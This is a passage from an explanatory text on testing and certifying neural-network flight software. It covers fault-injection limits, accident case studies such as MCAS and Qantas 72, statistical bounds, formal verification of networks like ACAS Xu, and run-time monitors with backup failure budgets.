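Learned software adds more faults to test, because a fault can change the network itself. Computers usually store a weight in 32 bits, one of which holds its sign. If that bit flips, 0.6 becomes −0.6, the change that stopped the small altitude-holding network from correcting a climb. A network with a million weights has 32 million possible single-bit faults. Testing each for five minutes would take 2.7 million simulated hours, or about eight days at the pace of Centaur's training.

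### Injecting them

In desktop simulation, testers inject a fault by overwriting a value or changing the model of a part. Airbus simulated the A330's complete flight control system before it built the equipment, and engineers could set several hundred inputs and watch the effects. Once the computers existed, engineers fed them artificial signals on test benches. They also used an "iron bird", a ground rig with the aircraft's systems installed and powered as in flight, and sometimes connected it to a flight simulator. Flight tests came last, on aircraft that recorded more than 10,000 flight control parameters.

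Each step makes the faults more realistic and reduces the number that engineers can test. In the air, test pilots can shut down an engine or switch off a computer, but they can't cut a hydraulic line. A rig running day and night can complete about 105,000 five-minute tests a year. At that rate, testing every pair of 200 failures in one set of flight conditions would take 69 days, and testing every group of three would take 12.5 years.

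### Counting the combinations

Suppose the list contains 200 failure modes, a modest number when one air data unit has 530 entries. The number of pairs is

$$\binom{200}{2}=\frac{200\times199}{2}=19{,}900$$

and the number of triples is

$$\binom{200}{3}=\frac{200\times199\times198}{6}=1{,}313{,}400$$

The software may handle a failure in cruise but not on a wet runway, so testers should repeat each case in different conditions. Ten phases of flight and 20 kinds of weather give 200 combinations. The table is based on five minutes per run.

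| What the test varies | Runs | Simulated hours | Time at Centaur's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure | 40,000 | 3,300 | 14 minutes |
| Two failures | 4 million | 332,000 | 1 day |
| Three failures | 263 million | 22 million | 66 days |
| Four failures | 12.9 billion | 1.1 billion | 9 years |
| Three failures, ten possible start times for each | 263 billion | 22 billion | 180 years |
| The same, with five severities for each failure | 33 trillion | 2.7 trillion | 22,500 years |

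If each failure is simply on or off, every combination of three failures could be tested in fewer simulated hours than the 40 million for the human accident rate. Timing and severity make the count unmanageable. An engine can lose power before or after a sensor freezes, and a control surface can jam at any angle. Wind speed, weight, centre of gravity and temperature also vary continuously. Adding six such variables with only ten values each multiplies the last row by a million, to more than 22 billion years, and still leaves gaps between the values.

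Most of these combinations are extremely unlikely. If each of the 200 failures occurs independently once in 100,000 hours, the chance of at least two on a flight of average length is about one in 89,000, and the chance of at least three is about one in 57 million. Software that crashed every time three independent failures occurred on the same flight would add only about a tenth to today's fatal accident rate. But those crashes would still be about seven times as frequent as the standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours allows.

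Several systems are more likely to fail together from a common cause than independently. In 2010 an engine burst on a Qantas A380 near Singapore, and the debris cut through wiring, fuel and hydraulic systems at once. Bird strikes, lightning, fires and maintenance errors can also cause several failures together. Tests that pick three faults at random will rarely produce a combination that a single cause would, so testers should also simulate the causes, such as engine fragments leaving in different directions, and use the aircraft simulation to calculate what breaks.

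### Where exhaustive testing works

Some programs are small enough to test on every possible input. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, measured how quickly an automated test system could check a control algorithm already in use. It managed 320 cases a second on each processor core. From this, Ashmore projected that 32 cores could exhaustively test a program with three 8-bit integers and three on/off flags within a day. Those inputs have 27 bits in total, so there are

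$$2^{27}\approx134\text{ million}$$

cases, which would actually take less than four hours at that speed. Most of the time goes on checking the answers against a formal specification. Without the checks, each core could run about a million cases a second.

Every additional 8-bit input multiplies the work by 256. The test would take 39 days with one more input and 27 years with two more. The altitude-holding network has only two inputs. If each had 16 bits, the same system could check all 4.3 billion cases in about five days, provided someone had specified which commands were acceptable. A camera image of 100 by 100 grey pixels has 80,000 bits, and no computer could run through all its possible values.

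Even a complete test of single inputs can miss faults that depend on what the software has stored in memory, such as the Boeing 787's counter overflow, and it can't reveal a wrong specification. When one part of the input range matters most, Ashmore suggests testing only that part. If a safety function must act under a few million conditions, testers can run all of them and show that it never fails to act. They then need separate evidence that it doesn't act when it shouldn't.

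An aircraft itself can have too many combinations of control settings to measure. NASA's GL-10, an experimental aircraft whose wing tilts for vertical take-off, has nine control surfaces and ten motors, and their effects depend on each other. NASA engineer Eugene Heim calculated that assessing its aerodynamics conventionally would take 45 billion years, according to Aerospace America. Trying nine settings of each surface and motor at one combination per second would take about 43 billion years, which is close to Heim's figure.

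Heim's number is about measuring an aircraft, not testing its software, and Heim used it to argue for a shortcut. In NASA's Learn-to-Fly project, a program moves all the controls at once during flight and works out each one's effect from how the aircraft responds. This works because similar settings usually produce similar forces, so a model can estimate the effects of untried combinations. Testers have much less reason to assume that a neural network will behave well between two tested points.

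### Covering every pair or triple

Combinatorial testing reduces the count by requiring only that every pair of settings, or every triple, appears in at least one run. Four flights are enough to cover all pairs of three yes-or-no conditions:

| Flight | Icing | Crosswind | Engine failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. Testing every combination of all the conditions would take eight flights. The number of flights saved grows quickly with more conditions. Six conditions with five values each have 15,625 combinations, but 25 well-chosen flights cover every pair of values and 125 cover every triple.

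The method assumes that each failure requires only a few settings to coincide. Richard Kuhn and colleagues at NIST examined failure reports from medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. They found in 2004 that one or two settings triggered most of the failures and none needed more than six. The four test flights in the example would miss a crash that requires icing, a crosswind and a failed engine together.

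Conventional code often contains decisions that depend on two or three conditions, which helps explain the NIST result. A network adds up contributions from all its inputs, so a small change in many of them can matter more than a large change in two. For example, slight changes to thousands of pixels can make a vision network misclassify an image. Testing every combination of three weather settings is still useful for a network, but a developer can't use the NIST figures to estimate how many of the network's failures such a test would find.

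For equipment failures, much of the saving disappears. Eleven flights can cover every pair among 200 on/off failures, but in the standard construction one flight has no failures and the other ten have about 120 each, which would crash almost any aircraft, whatever was flying it. If testers allow at most three failures per flight, covering all the pairs takes about 6,700 flights. Repeating these in all 200 flight conditions takes 1.3 million runs, or 111,000 simulated hours, about 200 times fewer than running every triple. At Centaur's pace the runs would take eight hours, so a developer could repeat them after every update.

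Passing this kind of test doesn't establish a failure rate, because the test cases don't follow the operational profile. The test also covers only the failures and settings on the list.

### MCAS and the missing alerts

MCAS, the software involved in both 737 MAX crashes, could move the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor showed a high angle of attack. Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would respond if MCAS did this by mistake, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator. The simulator moved the stabiliser at the right speed and for the right length of time, and pilots felt the extra force on the controls and saw the trim wheel turn. Boeing classified the failure as "major", two classes below "catastrophic".

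Boeing did not simulate the sensor fault that could set MCAS off. In the accidents, one bad sensor also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and the speed and altitude displays on the two sides disagreed. The crews had to understand all this while MCAS pushed the nose down, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS commanded the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes.

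Developers of learned software could easily repeat this mistake, because overwriting one value is the simplest way to inject a fault. They might test the software on a runaway stabiliser while every sensor reads correctly, although in the real emergency the airspeed and altitude readings would also be wrong. Even millions of such runs would not include the situation the crews faced. Injecting the fault at the sensor, and letting the simulated aircraft's systems pass on its effects, would have produced the missing alerts without anyone having to list them.

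### Qantas 72 and the second spike

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an A330, suddenly pitched nose down while cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia. The movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt toward the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

One of the three air data units had started sending brief false values, called spikes. To guard against false readings, the flight control computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds when one angle-of-attack reading disagreed with the others, then accepted the next reading as valid. On this flight, a second spike was present 1.2 seconds after the first one began. The computers accepted it, calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall and commanded the nose down.

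The failure analysis for the unit did include "indeterminate output", meaning that a reading could take any value. The estimated rate of undetected failures of this kind for angle of attack was 0.11 per million flight hours, but the analysis did not cover repeated spikes. Airbus told the investigators that testing all possible types and combinations of inputs was not practical. Airbus had introduced the flaw when it redesigned this part of the software to fix a different problem, found on a test flight in December 1991. The new version passed its own safety assessment, simulations and tests.

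The ATSB knew of only three cases of the spikes in over 128 million hours of unit operation, two of them from the same unit. Only one case had upset an aircraft, in over 28 million flight hours by A330s and the similar A340s. The investigators judged this rate acceptable for a hazardous failure condition, for which the limit is one in 10 million hours. A single event is weak evidence that the true rate is within this limit, since at 95 percent confidence it could be as high as one in 5.9 million hours.

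With three units per aircraft, the spikes appeared about once in 14 million flight hours. A random test of 40 million simulated hours would probably have included them, but only if someone had programmed them into the simulator. Injecting them deliberately would have been much quicker. If testers had added a spike lasting a tenth of a second, then another at a random moment in the next ten seconds, about one run in 100 would have hit the gap in the protection. The ATSB thinks engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically checking how the software handled every type of input, especially when it switched between modes.

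### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US accident records. BEA, the French investigation agency, reports in its notice *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* that the movement lasted four to five seconds and probably happened as control switched from one elevator and aileron computer to another.

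Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data essential to the flight controls. Regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight. The problem potentially involved about 6,000 aircraft, and on 1 December Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 still needed the fix. In the US, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) applied to 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 might need the change.

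Engineers had known for decades that a high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes the usual defences, including error-correcting memory and separate computers that vote on the result. When Daniels worked on the A380's landing gear, the software kept three copies of all critical data. The suspect A320 software was a recent update. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reports that it was meant to protect against loss of control. Most of the repairs restored the previous version.

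The cause remains unproven. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, calls the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. It warns that in the worst case the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Daniels suspects that the update added a function that the other computers did not cross-check, but calls this a guess. If Airbus is right about radiation, the new software was vulnerable to a fault that was on the standard lists. A developer would then have to repeat all the fault tests, including the bit flips, for every version.

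### How often something new will appear

Nobody can count the emergencies missing from a list, but it is possible to estimate how often they will occur. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom Good had worked on breaking German codes. If *N* events have occurred and *n*₁ kinds of event have appeared exactly once, then

$$P(\text{next event is of a new kind})\approx\frac{n_1}{N}$$

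We can see why by removing one event at random from the record. If it was the only one of its kind, it would be new to someone who had seen only the others. The chance of picking such an event is *n*₁/*N*, and the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is about the same.

Suppose airlines record every malfunction on 5 million flights, about two months of flying by the world's large jets. At NASA's figure of a malfunction on 20 percent of flights, they would record a million. If 30 kinds of malfunction appear exactly once, the chance that the next malfunction is of a new kind is 30 in a million, so a new kind would appear about once in 167,000 flights. The 30 is a made-up figure, and chance alone could easily have made it 20 or 40.

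Fatal accidents now occur once in 5.6 million flights, so on these figures crews meet about 34 malfunctions of a kind nobody had listed for every fatal accident. Software that crashed in one of every 34 such malfunctions would match the human accident rate even if it never crashed for any other reason. It would therefore have to survive about 97 percent of them to be as safe as crews, and about 99.7 percent to be ten times safer.

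This calculation needs records from real flights. A simulator produces only the kinds of faults and emergencies that someone programmed, so in a long enough test every kind will have appeared at least twice. The estimate then falls to zero, but only because the test has covered everything the simulator can produce. Records from flights with human crews are suitable because most malfunctions don't depend on who is flying. A developer could therefore make the estimate before the learned software carries anyone, though the estimate would leave out any new kinds of trouble that the software itself causes.

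The records also have to be thorough. Between 2003 and 2008, Qantas logged 116 fault messages from its A330s' air data units, apart from the three spike cases. It sent the unit for examination after only 24 of them, and the manufacturer learned of problems only when a unit arrived. The spikes had occurred on the same aircraft in 2006 without affecting its flight path, but Airbus did not know about that case until after the 2008 accident. Each unrecognised event like this makes the estimate too low. The estimate also depends on how analysts sort events, because narrower categories produce more kinds of event that appear only once.

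New equipment can also make an old record misleading. Two months of A320 flights before the suspect update would not have shown any fault the update introduced.

### Withholding emergencies from training

A developer can imitate an unlisted emergency by leaving some kinds of emergency out of training and using them only in the test. If the software has trained on engine failures and frozen sensors but never on a jammed rudder, its performance with a jammed rudder gives some idea of how it would handle other unexpected emergencies.

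NASA's Learn-to-Fly flights came close to such a test. According to Aerospace America, researchers in Virginia commanded a model aircraft into unstable flight. Its software, which had no advance model of the aircraft's aerodynamics, levelled it in less than two seconds, moments after a human pilot had tried by remote control and failed. But the software works by adapting in flight, which regulators still treat as a research topic, and the result covers only one kind of trouble in one small aircraft.

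The number of kinds of faults and emergencies tested matters far more than the number of runs. Software that lands safely 10,000 times with a jammed rudder has been tested on only one kind. If it handles ten withheld kinds without a crash, the developer can claim with 95 percent confidence only that it would fail on fewer than 26 percent of similar kinds. Showing 97 percent success, as in the malfunction example, takes about 100 withheld kinds with no failures, and showing 99.7 percent takes about 1,000.

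Those figures assume that the withheld kinds of emergency are a random sample of what the software will meet. They probably aren't, because engineers can withhold only emergencies they already know about, and the unknown ones may be unknown because they are stranger. The test can also be too easy if the software has practised a closely related emergency, such as a right engine failure when left engine failures are withheld.

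Withholding emergencies from training also conflicts with making the software as safe as possible. Few people would want to fly with a version that had deliberately never practised a jammed rudder. The developer could train several versions, withhold different emergencies from each, and then train a final version on all of them. Testing each earlier version on the emergencies it had not practised would measure how well the training method prepares software for surprises. The developer would then have to assume that the method had prepared the final version at least as well.

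Choosing the withheld kinds of malfunction by date avoids most of these problems. The developer freezes the finished software, and the regulator then collects new kinds of malfunction from airline service, recreates them in a simulator and tests the software on each. Nobody could have trained the software on these malfunctions or picked which ones occurred. At one new kind per 167,000 flights, the world's large jets would supply 100 in about six months. Six months is slow for a company that updates its software every month, and engineers would have to reconstruct each malfunction accurately enough for the result to count.

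## What can proofs, monitors and a narrower task contribute?

The longest tests in the earlier calculations are for software with full control of an airliner. If learned flight software has a smaller task and conventional equipment checks its answers, mistakes do less harm, so regulators can tolerate more of them. A much shorter test can then show that the software is good enough.

### Landing by camera

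Xwing's runway detector has a narrow task. It only finds the corners of the runway in a camera image. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains that conventional code then calculates the aircraft's position from those corners. Another conventional function checks that the corners form a possible runway and that the position hasn't suddenly jumped. The aircraft also compares the result with GPS and radio guidance from the airport.

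With these checks in place, Durand and colleagues class a missed runway as a major failure and allow it once in 10,000 approaches. They class a wrong pitch angle as catastrophic. The table uses the 3/*r* rule to show how many failure-free approaches each limit requires at 95 percent confidence. The last column is based on 400 approaches a week, about the rate Xwing's cargo airline was flying in 2023.

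| Failure | Class | Limit per approach | Approaches needed | Time at 400 a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway not detected | Major | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 17 months |
| Wrong latitude | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1,400 years |
| Wrong pitch angle | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 144,000 years |

The limits come from an illustrative analysis. If a regulator required a limit of 1 in 100,000, the usual figure for a major failure, the first test would need 300,000 approaches.

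The approaches also have to be independent. Durand and colleagues kept 3,488 real images for the final test, but from only nine flights. Images from one landing share a runway, lighting and weather, so the whole set amounts to little more than nine independent trials. Nine approaches without a miss would show only that the detector misses fewer than 28 percent of runways. The researchers instead estimated its failure rate with a targeted search in simulation, so their estimate includes the simulator's errors.

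That estimate was 0.58 percent, or 58 times the limit. Durand and colleagues suggest several remedies, including switching the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the limit. Other equipment would have to guide the aircraft to that point, which is 80 seconds from the runway at 90 knots.

They also train the network on every runway it will use in service, across 65 airports, and call this "healthy" overfitting. Developers normally try to prevent a network from memorising its training examples, but memorising runways does no harm if the aircraft never lands anywhere else. Adding an airport would mean collecting new images, retraining the network and testing it again.

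How much testing a network needs can depend more on its role than on its design. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel) considers three systems that use the same network to recognise airport signs. A system that only reads the signs aloud to a pilot needs assurance level D. One that can brake the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign, but that the pilot can override, needs level C. One that taxis the aircraft by itself needs level B or A. Under the usual limits on failure rate, the network would need about 3,000 hours of failure-free testing at level D and 3 billion at level A.

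### From a safety limit to a single image

A limit for the whole system doesn't tell developers how accurate the network must be on each image. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works this out for a system that warns a taxiing crew about "no entry" signs. The system may miss two signs in 10,000. It examines 12 successive images and confirms a sign if the network finds one in at least six of them, so it misses a sign when the network fails on seven or more. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

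$$P(\text{sign missed})=\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^i(1-p)^{12-i}$$

When *p* is 0.1, the system misses one sign in 20,000, which is a quarter of the limit. It reaches the limit when *p* is about 0.124. A network that fails on one image in ten could therefore be good enough, and developers can measure that error rate with a modest amount of data.

But successive images of the same sign are far from independent. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network misses it in all 12 images. The miss rate per image rises only from 10 percent to 10.09 percent, yet the system now misses more than one sign in 1,000, over five times the limit. Pai acknowledges this dependence and uses the independence assumption only to set the requirement. Developers must then verify the finished system on realistic image sequences. Testing the limit directly would take about 15,000 signs without a miss.

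### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits how much a network's error rate on new inputs can differ from its error rate on the examples the developer has. For a finished network and *n* independent test examples, the simplest version is Hoeffding's inequality:

$$P\big(|\text{true error rate}-\text{measured error rate}|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Pai wants the two rates to be within 1.2 percentage points of each other with 99.9 percent confidence, which takes 26,393 independent images regardless of the network's size. But if each sign supplies only about one independent image, this requires about 26,000 signs, more than the 15,000 in the direct test. Pai notes that other statistical methods could reduce the number of images needed.

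The inequality is poorly suited to rare failures because the number of examples it requires grows with the square of the precision. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the measured failure rate is within 1 in 10,000 of the true rate takes 184 million examples. A test of 30,000 examples with no failures can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence.

Classical bounds from learning theory try to do without separate test data by using the network's error on its training examples. That is harder, because the training program chose the weights that did best on those examples. The bound therefore has to hold for every network that training could have produced. If there are *M* of them, the gap between the two error rates is at most

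$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. Each 32-bit weight multiplies *M* by about 4.3 billion. For the small altitude-holding network, with nine numbers and 100,000 training examples, the gap is at most about 3 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. For a network with a million weights, the same formula gives about 1,050 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100 percent. Bringing that down to 3 points would take some 12 billion examples.

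Large networks usually do far better on new inputs than this formula suggests. The formula is loose because it allows for every possible setting of the weights, including a vast number that training would never reach. Researchers have developed tighter bounds based on properties such as the size of the weights. But EASA's *MLEAP*, a two-year study that Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis finished in 2024, warns that some of these measures get worse as networks generalise better.

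The MLEAP team tried several bounds on three aviation tasks: transcribing controllers' radio instructions, spotting damage in photographs of aircraft, and giving collision-avoidance advice. For moderately sized networks, the bounds were precise enough to add confidence that test results would hold in service. For deep networks, which have many layers, they were inconclusive. The team also asked what 95 percent accuracy means if we don't know how the errors are distributed. A damage detector with that accuracy might miss one dent in 20 at random, or it might miss all damage from lightning strikes.

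Even a tight bound applies only if inputs in service come from the same distribution as the test data. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean examined this condition in two joint projects called CoDANN. The first, in 2020, studied generalisation using a camera-based landing system, and the second used a system that looks for other aircraft. The second project's public report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), calls checking that inputs fit the expected distribution "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. It adds that developers can lose a guarantee when they move the network to the aircraft's computer, or when they try several versions on the same test data without careful controls.

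### Proving what a network will do

A test samples some of the inputs, but a mathematical proof can cover all of them within a chosen range. The altitude-holding network is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose the aircraft is at least 100 feet too high and is not descending, so *e* is −1 or less and *v* is 0 or more. The sum inside the first neuron is then at most −0.7, so *h*₁ is 0. The second neuron gives at least 0.9. Therefore

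$$\text{pitch}\le -0.8\times0.9+0.1=-0.62$$

Under these conditions, which cover infinitely many combinations of height and climb rate, the network always commands at least 0.62 degrees nose down. An attempt to prove the same for the faulty network, in which one weight changed from 0.6 to −0.6, fails and produces a counterexample. A test with full code coverage had missed this fault.

This works because each neuron either passes on its sum or outputs zero. Once we know which neurons output zero, the whole network is a linear formula. Two neurons give at most four cases, but 300 neurons can give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one at a time.

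In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that avoids checking most of these cases. They used it on ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for drones. Other researchers had compressed its large table of advice into 45 networks, each with five inputs, 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 weights and biases. The inputs were the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both.

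They proved that none of the 42 networks they checked would ever advise that the way was clear when another aircraft was almost directly ahead and approaching nearly head-on. The proof covered only distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, with both aircraft flying at about 570 knots or more. In another check, the aircraft were well separated in height and the previous advice was a gentle left turn, so a network should have repeated that advice or reported no conflict, but Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. Some of the calculations took more than a day.

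Verification programs have improved greatly since then. By 2022, an annual competition for them included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, and the best programs proved some properties of it. But those properties were local, meaning that the classifier's answer stays the same when a particular image changes slightly. EASA's study found that most robustness properties that current tools can verify are local, except for networks with few inputs. Durand and colleagues rejected formal verification for the runway detector because the tools didn't scale to networks of that kind. They also point out that most methods cover noise in individual pixels but not other changes, such as changes in brightness.

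It is also hard to state what to prove about software that uses camera images. An engineer can write "the other aircraft is 1,500 feet ahead" as a condition on the inputs of ACAS Xu, but nobody has a formula for which pixel values show a runway.

Designers can simplify a network so that a program can verify it. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) use an existing network of this sort in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study for the FAA. The network helps keep an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. Its creators wanted to analyse it with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, so they removed the sky and the aircraft's nose from each picture, converted it to greyscale and reduced it from 32,768 pixels to 128. The resulting network has only about 2,300 weights and biases. Simplifying the pictures also discards detail that might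 help the network recognise an unusual situation.

### Why a proof about a network is not a proof about a flight

A proof can be correct and still establish little about safety. One property proved of the ACAS Xu networks is that they recognise a conflict when another aircraft is approaching head-on. But at the speeds the property covers, the two aircraft close the 1,800 feet between them in less than a second, which leaves no time for any advice to help. Whether a drone avoids the collision depends on the advice it received much earlier, how quickly it turned, and what the other aircraft did.

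Engineers can cover a whole encounter by combining the network with a mathematical model of the aircraft. They calculate every state the aircraft could reach after one step, then every state it could reach from those, and so on. The exact set of states is too complicated to calculate, so they have to include some states that can't occur, and these can accumulate until the result is too vague to use. The proof also depends on the model of the aircraft, so it has a simulation gap, as simulated test hours do.

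Proofs usually assume that the sensor readings are correct and the arithmetic is exact. But an aircraft's computer rounds numbers, which can change the software's output when it is close to the threshold between two answers. The property being proved can also be wrong, as the specification of the 737 MAX's software was.

A looser kind of proof can include networks that are too large to verify directly. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) describes replacing the network with a table of how often it gives each right or wrong answer in tests. A program can then prove how often the complete system would break a safety rule. The proof is only as reliable as those tests, so they still need representative data.

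Formal proof is advancing faster for conventional code. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that AI systems now write machine-checked proofs for such code, and these proofs could strengthen the code around a neural network.

### Run-time monitors and their failure budget

A run-time monitor is a simpler, separately approved function that checks the learned software in flight and switches control to a backup when a limit is reached. The limit can apply to the inputs, such as a picture too dark for the camera system, or to the outputs, such as a command that would take the aircraft too close to the ground. Agogino and colleagues add that a monitor can check whether the surroundings match the assumptions behind the software.

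The attraction is easy to see in numbers. Suppose the learned software makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup together fail to prevent an accident once in a million such errors. If the two fail independently, the rate of catastrophic failures is

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}\text{ per hour}$$

which just meets the airliner limit. Showing that the learned software errs less than once in 1,000 hours takes only about 3,000 failure-free hours.

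Now suppose that a share *c* of the errors has a cause that also defeats the monitor or the backup. If *λ* is the error rate of the learned software and *q* is the chance that the protection fails for other reasons, the rate becomes

$$r=\lambda\,[\,c+(1-c)\,q\,]$$

The next table keeps the same values of *λ* and *q*.

| Errors with a shared cause | Catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in a billion hours |
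| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9.9 million hours |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 hours |

If 1 percent of the learned software's errors have a cause that also makes the backup fail, the system becomes 10,000 times more dangerous. A better backup would hardly help, because almost all accidents would come from that shared cause. To get back to one accident in a billion hours, the learned software would have to err no more than once in 10 million hours, and showing that would take 30 million failure-free hours.

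Shared causes of failure are common in aviation. Ice can block the probes that supply airspeed to both the learned software and its monitor. Low sun can blind a camera that both use, and GPS jamming can cause errors in the system meant to check the camera.

Paul and colleagues give their runway alignment system three cameras, each connected to its own network, because a failure could be catastrophic. The flight management system must announce a failure if all three networks' outputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This protects against a broken camera, but darkness affects all three cameras. In tests of the network used in the study, the mean squared error was four to six times as large at night as in the daytime conditions. If the three networks made similar errors in the dark, their outputs would agree and the system would not announce a failure.

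Testing cannot easily show that shared causes are rare enough. To show with 95 percent confidence that they account for fewer than one error in a million, testers would have to observe 3 million errors without finding one that had a shared cause. At one error per 1,000 hours, that would take 3 billion hours, as long as it would take to test the whole system without relying on the monitor. Testers could provoke errors much faster in a simulator, but those errors might not have the shared causes that occur in service.

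The argument for a monitor must therefore rest mainly on its design. The argument is much stronger if the monitor uses different sensors and works on a different principle, and if engineers can read and analyse all its code. A function that compares a radio altimeter's reading with a fixed minimum height shares few failures with a network that interprets camera images. A second network trained on the same images would be a far weaker check.

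### False alarms and flights without a safe backup

A monitor can also intervene when nothing is wrong. If it makes ten checks a second and gives a false alarm once in a million checks, it will intervene needlessly about once every 28 flight hours. Tightening its limits catches more real errors but causes more false alarms.

False alarms also use up the failure budget, because every change of control carries some risk. Suppose the monitor gives one false alarm every 100 hours, and one in a million switches to the backup causes a catastrophe. False alarms alone would cause one catastrophe every 100 million hours, ten times the limit. They would also account for ten of every 11 interventions. Crews or remote operators who have seen many false alarms may be slower to respond to a real alarm.

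The backup needs a safe action and enough time to carry it out. During an approach, it can often climb away and try again. After touchdown, it may have only a few seconds before the aircraft leaves the runway. Paul and colleagues don't specify how long a cycle lasts in their alignment system, but their training images were one second apart. At that rate, ten cycles of disagreement would take ten seconds, during which an aircraft rolling at 60 knots would cover about 300 metres. Announcing a failure also doesn't steer the aircraft, and one of the two versions they consider has no human to hear it.

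A simple backup is often least useful in the emergencies where learned software might outperform pilots. A conventional autopilot designed for an intact aircraft may be unable to fly one with a damaged wing. A monitor can even prevent the right response. In 2009, a US Airways crew landed an A320 on the Hudson River after birds disabled both engines, and all 155 people on board survived. A monitor designed to prevent any descent close to the ground except towards a runway would have intervened during that landing.

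Designers could relax the limits in an emergency, but the monitor would then have to recognise emergencies, which would make it more complex and so harder to trust. According to AVSI, an aerospace industry research group, it is an open question when a design with a monitor and a backup cannot work.

### The evidence US agencies have asked for

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), published by the US government, covers research done from September 2021 to September 2024. The project assessed run-time monitoring and contingency management, which means planning what an aircraft will do when something fails. It found that learned systems need better methods for managing uncertainty, and recommended standards and certification processes written specifically for AI. It also called for more research on real-time monitoring and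 on how people work with such systems.

NASA's 2024 recommendations, by Agogino and colleagues, are more specific about the evidence developers should provide. Developers should show that the training and test data cover the operating conditions, that the accuracy targets follow from the safety limits of the whole system, and that the network still meets those targets after they transfer it to the aircraft's computer. If the network can't perform well on some inputs, the surrounding system has to keep those inputs from reaching it. The recommendations cover only fixed networks from supervised learning, not controllers trained by trial and error, and they don't specify how much evidence is enough for a given level of risk.

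Paul and colleagues found a similar gap when they tried to build a safety argument for one catastrophic case. Their open questions include how to assign a failure probability to a network, as engineers do for a sensor, and how to detect its failures reliably in flight. Without that probability and a detection rate, nobody can complete the failure budget for a monitored system.
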